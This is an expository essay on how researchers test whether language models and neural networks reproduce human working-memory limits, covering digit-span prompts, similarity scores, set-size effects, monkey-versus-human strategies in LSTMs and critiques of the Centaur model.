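The store made Qwen3-8B perform much more like people, but Claude Opus 4.6 still had a perfect digit span. Because an entry can be any length, four entries could hold the whole list. The real restriction is the prompt's instruction to form chunks of one to three items and never put a long run in one entry. Four chunks of three make 12 digits, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 must have stored more per entry than the prompt allowed. The score therefore measures how closely a model follows the instruction. A firm limit on the length of each entry would be a better test of limited memory.

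### What the similarity score measures

Wang and colleagues compare whole groups using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to become the scores in the other. For groups of equal size, one can calculate it by sorting both sets of scores, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. Wang and colleagues divide the distance by the range of possible scores and subtract the result from 1, so identical distributions have a similarity of 1.

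If three people have digit spans of 5, 7 and 9 and a model scores 7 on all three runs, the differences are 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.33. Dividing by 20 gives .07, so the similarity is .93. If the model scores 20 every time, the differences are 15, 13 and 11, and the similarity is only .35. A model that scores 7 every time has the same average as the people, but its similarity is slightly below 1 because its scores do not vary.

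The penalty for a lack of variation is small. In the published table, every model's digit span with the store is a whole number, so either each model had the same span on every run or there was only one run. Qwen3-8B's constant span of 7 still has a similarity of .93. Llama 3 8B's average span with the store was 0, so it could not repeat even the shortest lists, yet its similarity rose from .32 to .68. The similarity rose because 0 is closer to 7 than 20 is, even though the model's behaviour became less human in any ordinary sense.

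### The same score with different errors

The score also doesn't show what a person or model forgets. Suppose a person swaps two digits when recalling an eight-digit list, and a model stops after the fifth digit. Both have failed at eight digits, and both could end up with a span of seven.

Wang and colleagues examined the wrong answers in digit span and found such differences. When the models had been reminded of human limits, 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% for people. A typical wrong answer repeated a long list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. With the store, models often gave only the beginning of the list. The researchers also calculated how often a digit was wrong if the one before it was wrong:

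- people: 71%
- models reminded of human limits: 56%
- models with the store: 94%

People's errors tend to come in runs, as they would if someone left out a digit and shifted all the later ones. Runs are less common when the errors are isolated wrong digits, and an answer that stops early almost always contains one.

The missing endings probably come from the prompt as well, because it tells the model to start from the beginning of the list and to accept losing the rest once the entries are full. The comparison for the reminder prompt has a different weakness. Five of the nine models still had perfect digit spans of 20 with that prompt, so they made no digit-span errors to analyse, and the 87% must come from the other four.

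A simulated student would need to forget the same things as a real one. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten invented biographies, each in four versions: one in simple language, one in harder language, one that repeated the key facts and one with irrelevant details added. A hundred people each read one version and answered ten questions from memory. The researchers checked whether a model could predict which of two texts people would remember better. The best model, Llama 3 8B with the store, was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models improved less consistently.

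With 100 readers for 40 texts, each human average comes from two or three people. A difference between two texts could easily reflect who happened to read them, so even a perfect simulation of human memory would often disagree with these averages. The 65% may understate how well the model predicts what people forget. A fair test would need many more readers per text.

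## What a matching or failing curve shows about a model

A model could make the same errors as people for different reasons. For example, the psychologist Samuel Gershman has co-written two explanations of the set-size effect, and only one involves a capacity that items have to share.

### Two causes of one set-size effect

In the first explanation, by Jakob and colleagues, memory is a noisy channel that can carry only a certain number of bits. Each remembered colour has its own group of neurons, each neuron has a preferred colour, and the remembered colour is the preference of whichever neuron fires. Leaving out a term for how often each colour has come up before, the probability that neuron i fires next is

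p(i) = e^(β cos(θ − φᵢ)) / sum of e^(β cos(θ − φⱼ)) over all neurons j

where θ is the true colour as an angle on a colour wheel, φᵢ is the neuron's preferred colour, and β is the gain, or how sharply the neurons respond. Take eight neurons spaced evenly around the wheel. With a gain of 4, the correct neuron fires 60% of the time, which conveys about 1.5 bits about the colour. With a gain of 1, it fires only 27% of the time and conveys about 0.3 bits. A memory with a capacity of 1.5 bits could therefore hold one colour at a gain of 4, or five colours at a gain of 1. The model lowers the gain whenever it carries more information than its capacity allows, so every added colour makes the others less precise.

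The second explanation has no such limit. Bates, Alvarez and Gershman (2024), in *Scaling models of visual working memory to natural images*, used networks that other researchers had trained on photographs. They showed each network a display of one, two, four or eight coloured lines, then 360 versions of it, each with the tested line at a different angle. For each version, they measured how similar the network's activity was to its activity for the original, multiplied the similarity by a constant, and added random noise. They took the version with the highest result as the model's answer. The constant and the amount of noise were the same for every number of lines.

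Accuracy still fell as the number of lines grew. More lines activate more of the network's units, but the possible answers differ in only one line, so most of that activity is the same for all of them. Their similarity scores are therefore closer together, and noise can more easily give a wrong answer the highest score. In a simplified version, each line activates one unit, and turning the tested line activates a different unit instead. With M lines, the right answer has a similarity of 1 and a wrong one has (M − 1)/M. If the constant is 4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a model choosing between the right answer and one wrong answer is correct 99.8% of the time with one line, 92% with two, 76% with four and 64% with eight.

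Bates and colleagues say that the match with people may be a coincidence. They add that the two explanations may be compatible, since a limit on a network's total activity would change how similar its responses are.

Other findings separate the two accounts better than the set-size curve does. When a cue tells people which item is most likely to be tested, they remember that item more precisely. The capacity account explains this easily, because the cued item can get a larger share of the capacity. In the image networks, a cue changes nothing unless someone adds a form of attention, because the same lines are still on the screen. The capacity account also explains why a longer gap between trials can make up for a longer delay. It assumes a limit on the average amount of information memory carries over time, and it counts the gap as time when memory carries nothing.

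### How much a good fit proves

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a good fit to data is weak support for a theory by itself. A flexible theory might have fitted almost any result, and many different curves might fit highly variable data. Correctly predicting a result that everyone expected adds little support, even for a rigid theory. Roberts and Pashler recommended identifying the results a theory rules out and showing that some of them could plausibly have occurred.

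The set-size effect is a weak test of a model because almost every account of memory predicts that people will remember eight items less well than two. Jakob and colleagues compared their model with three others on eight sets of results. On the experiment they had used for fitting, which varied set size and cueing, none of the four models was clearly best.

A summary score can make a fit look better than it is, as WorM's slope scores did for a network that was much less accurate than people. One of Bates and colleagues' image networks, a vision transformer, could also correlate well with people on which trials were hard, even though its bias for nearly horizontal lines was the opposite of theirs. People remember such lines as more tilted than they were, while the transformer's errors were toward horizontal. The correlation missed this because it used only the size of the errors, not their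 direction. A second network, VGG-19, erred in the same direction as people, but its bias was only about a fifth as large. Both networks showed a set-size effect.

Flexible fitting cannot explain a human-like curve in a network that was never fitted to human data, such as one trained only to do a task or to label photographs. The match is stronger evidence that the network works as people do if fewer networks that work differently would also produce it. Suppose 90% of the models that work as people do would produce a certain curve, and so would 60% of those that don't. Finding the curve then multiplies the odds that a model works as people do by 1.5. If only 5% of the other models would produce it, finding it multiplies the odds by 18.

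Most networks are tuned to human data at least a little. Botvinick and Plaut stopped training when their network reached human accuracy. Bates and colleagues chose the constant and the layer of each network that best fitted the human answers. For VGG-19, the best layer was the 30th for indoor scenes, the 19th for line angles and the 7th for colours. These choices could not fit each set size separately, but they gave the models some help in matching human performance.

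Jakob and colleagues used a stricter test. They fitted their model to one experiment, then applied it to seven others without changing any parameters. These covered timing, the influence of previous trials and a bias towards common colours. In all seven, it was the most probable of the four models. They also used the model to predict that the previous trial should influence people more when they have more to remember, and confirmed this in existing data that apparently nobody had analysed for that purpose.

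The benchmark findings that Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues published in 2018 extend the same principle to working memory as a whole. A wrong model can easily produce one human-like curve by luck. If it had a 60% chance of reproducing each of ten independent findings, it would reproduce all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real findings overlap, so the true chance would be higher, but matching all ten would still be a much harder test than matching one curve. The test only works if the model keeps the same settings for every finding. WorM comes closer to meeting this condition than most comparisons because each network learned all ten tasks with one set of shared weights, but the networks that matched people on one task often failed on another.

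### Monkeys, people and partly trained networks

Networks can also help explain why two groups differ. In a task designed by Wittig and colleagues, monkeys and people see a series of pictures and say whether the last one matches the first. The correct answer is "yes" for A, B, C, A, but "no" for both B, A, C, A and B, C, A, A. Monkeys and people were similarly accurate on most versions of the task, but monkeys wrongly said "yes" to B, A, C, A more often than to B, C, A, A. People made both mistakes about equally often.

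Wittig and colleagues called the monkeys' pattern a recency-based strategy, which is confusing because the more recent repeat caused fewer errors. They suggested that monkeys might differ from people in language use, understanding of the rule or working-memory capacity.

In *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023) examined the last two possibilities with LSTMs. They varied the number of units from 5 to 500 to represent capacity, and the amount of training from 0 to 50,000 trials to represent understanding of the task. They trained ten networks of each size, which learned from rewards, as monkeys do.

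The researchers plotted how often a network responded "yes" against the position of the earlier matching picture. They drew a line through the false alarms, which are "yes" responses to repeats from the wrong position. The line's slope shows whether false alarms depend on position, and the residual is how far the rate of correct "yes" responses lies above the line. For example, if a network responds "yes" to 90% of true matches (at the first position), 20% of repeats from the second position and 10% from the third, the line predicts 30% at the first position. The residual is then 60 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate is 10% at both positions, the slope is zero and the residual is 80 points.

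Untrained networks answered at random. With training on the four-picture task with five possible pictures, networks of all sizes first showed the monkeys' pattern and ended with the human one. Larger networks needed less training to reach the human pattern. Tsuda and colleagues concluded that monkeys and people may be at different points in the same learning process. They considered experience with the task a major cause of the difference and capacity a further influence. The monkey-like stage did not appear on some other versions of the task, at least partly because the researchers tested too few trials or trained the networks too much between tests.

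The simulations show that one kind of learner can produce both patterns, but not that practice explains the difference between the two species. Laboratory monkeys train for months, while people can do the task within a day of hearing the rule. "Experience" in the networks must therefore stand for whatever people gain from instructions and from their lives before the experiment. A small network with a lot of training can also have the same curve as a large one with less, so we can't tell from the curve which of the two a monkey resembles.

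Tsuda and colleagues then found that the monkey-like curve arose because the network had not fully learned to keep the first two positions apart. The pictures in these networks were the numbers 1 to 5. The second picture moved the network's state in partly the same direction as the first, so a series that began with 2, 1 ended up close to one that began with 1. Among the false alarms to series with a 1 in second and last place, 68% came from series that began with 2 and only 0.3% from series that began with 5. A preference for certain positions cannot explain this difference, because it would cause equally many errors whichever picture came first.

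Tsuda and colleagues also trained networks with codes that made all five pictures equally different from one another. Averaged over ten networks, the errors were spread evenly, as they would be under a position-based strategy. But each network had its own uneven pattern, which the averaging hid. Averaging over people or monkeys could hide similar patterns, so they suggest checking whether individual monkeys' errors also depend on which picture came first.

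### Centaur, a model fitted to human choices

Unlike an untuned model, Centaur was trained on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a text dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The training adjusted a small set of added weights to make those choices more probable.

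The table shows the probability that each model typically gave to a person's actual choice, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Known task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
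| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the known experiments. Its advantage with three slot machines is partly due to a weak competing model. The researchers had fitted that cognitive model to a task with two machines, and its 38% is close to the 33% of random guessing. The logic questions came from a law school admission test. If each question had five options, as in the real test, giving every option the same probability would have done as well as Centaur.

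The most direct test of Centaur's memory came from Jeffrey Bowers, who had also disputed Botvinick and Plaut's model. He and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for people, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article in *Science* (2025). They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. In their critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, that its developers did not test it severely, and that even a human-like result would have explained nothing.

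A model can predict people well without sharing their limits, partly because it is given their earlier responses. Suppose people choose the same slot machine as last time on 90% of trials because they have learned which one pays more. A model that always repeats the previous choice will be right 90% of the time without using any information about the payouts. If it played by itself, it would stay with its first machine forever. Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate its own choices in three tasks, and in one of them it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8). But Musslick and co-authors (2025) found that Centaur was much worse at generating behaviour than at predicting it, and concluded that it is not yet a reliable substitute for participants.

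Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needed to know the task. They used the four tasks on which it had done best. With the instructions removed, or replaced by an instruction always to answer "J", Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When only the past choices remained, it beat them on two. Centaur did best with the original text, but Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical patterns. The result with the "J" instruction is weaker evidence than the others, because the text then showed a participant who did not always answer "J", and a model predicting that participant's next choice should disregard the instruction.

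A later experiment suggests that such models use more than past choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, the models lost about 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. However, this result may not apply to Centaur. On experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 beat the best model without the extra training.

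A model can also predict human choices well without this kind of training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks and found that, in some cases, they fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model works as people do because its output is human-like.

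A later paper by Binz and others, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), provides evidence on whether Centaur has merely learned its training tasks. Centaur's predictions on new tasks were closer to human behaviour than the original Llama's, but the average improvement was small (an effect size of 0.28).

The original article also partly answers the objection that prediction explains nothing. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers changed the theory to weigh both the number of good ratings and the reliability of the experts, and it then predicted the choices as well as Centaur. This use of Centaur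 requires only that its predictions be good, so its memory could be entirely unlike a person's.

### What a mismatch can mean

When a model's curve differs from the human one, the model as tested does not accurately describe how people perform that task. The curve depends on the instructions and the training as well as on the model's memory, so it does not show which of these caused the difference.

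When a model's curve doesn't match the human one, the model may have done a different task, as Hu and Lewis found for weak models on N-back. The mismatch may also come from a different training history, which changed the errors of Tsuda and colleagues' LSTMs from monkey-like to human-like while the number of units stayed the same. If more practice or a different mix of training tasks removes the mismatch, the architecture was not the obstacle. If the mismatch survives such changes but disappears when researchers restrict what the model can look up, a difference in the memory store is the likelier explanation. Interventions inside the model, such as Gong's removal of distracting letters in N-back, can then locate the cause more precisely than any curve.

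All three could be involved in Centaur's recall of 256 digits. The digits stay in its input, so it has a store that people lack. Llama could already copy long lists before the extra training on Psych-101, which consists largely of experiments on learning and decisions. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur doesn't take part in an experiment and only continues a story about a participant. Centaur failed at that task too, because in a believable story, a person who hears 256 digits gets most of them wrong.

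Training on thousands of digit-span sessions might teach Centaur to make errors after about seven digits. Its span would then match the human one, even though every digit was still in its input. A list such as 1492, 1776, 1914, 1969 could distinguish such a model from a person. The list has 16 digits, but someone who recognises the years has only four chunks to remember. A model that had only learned where people usually fail would probably start making errors in the digits of 1776.
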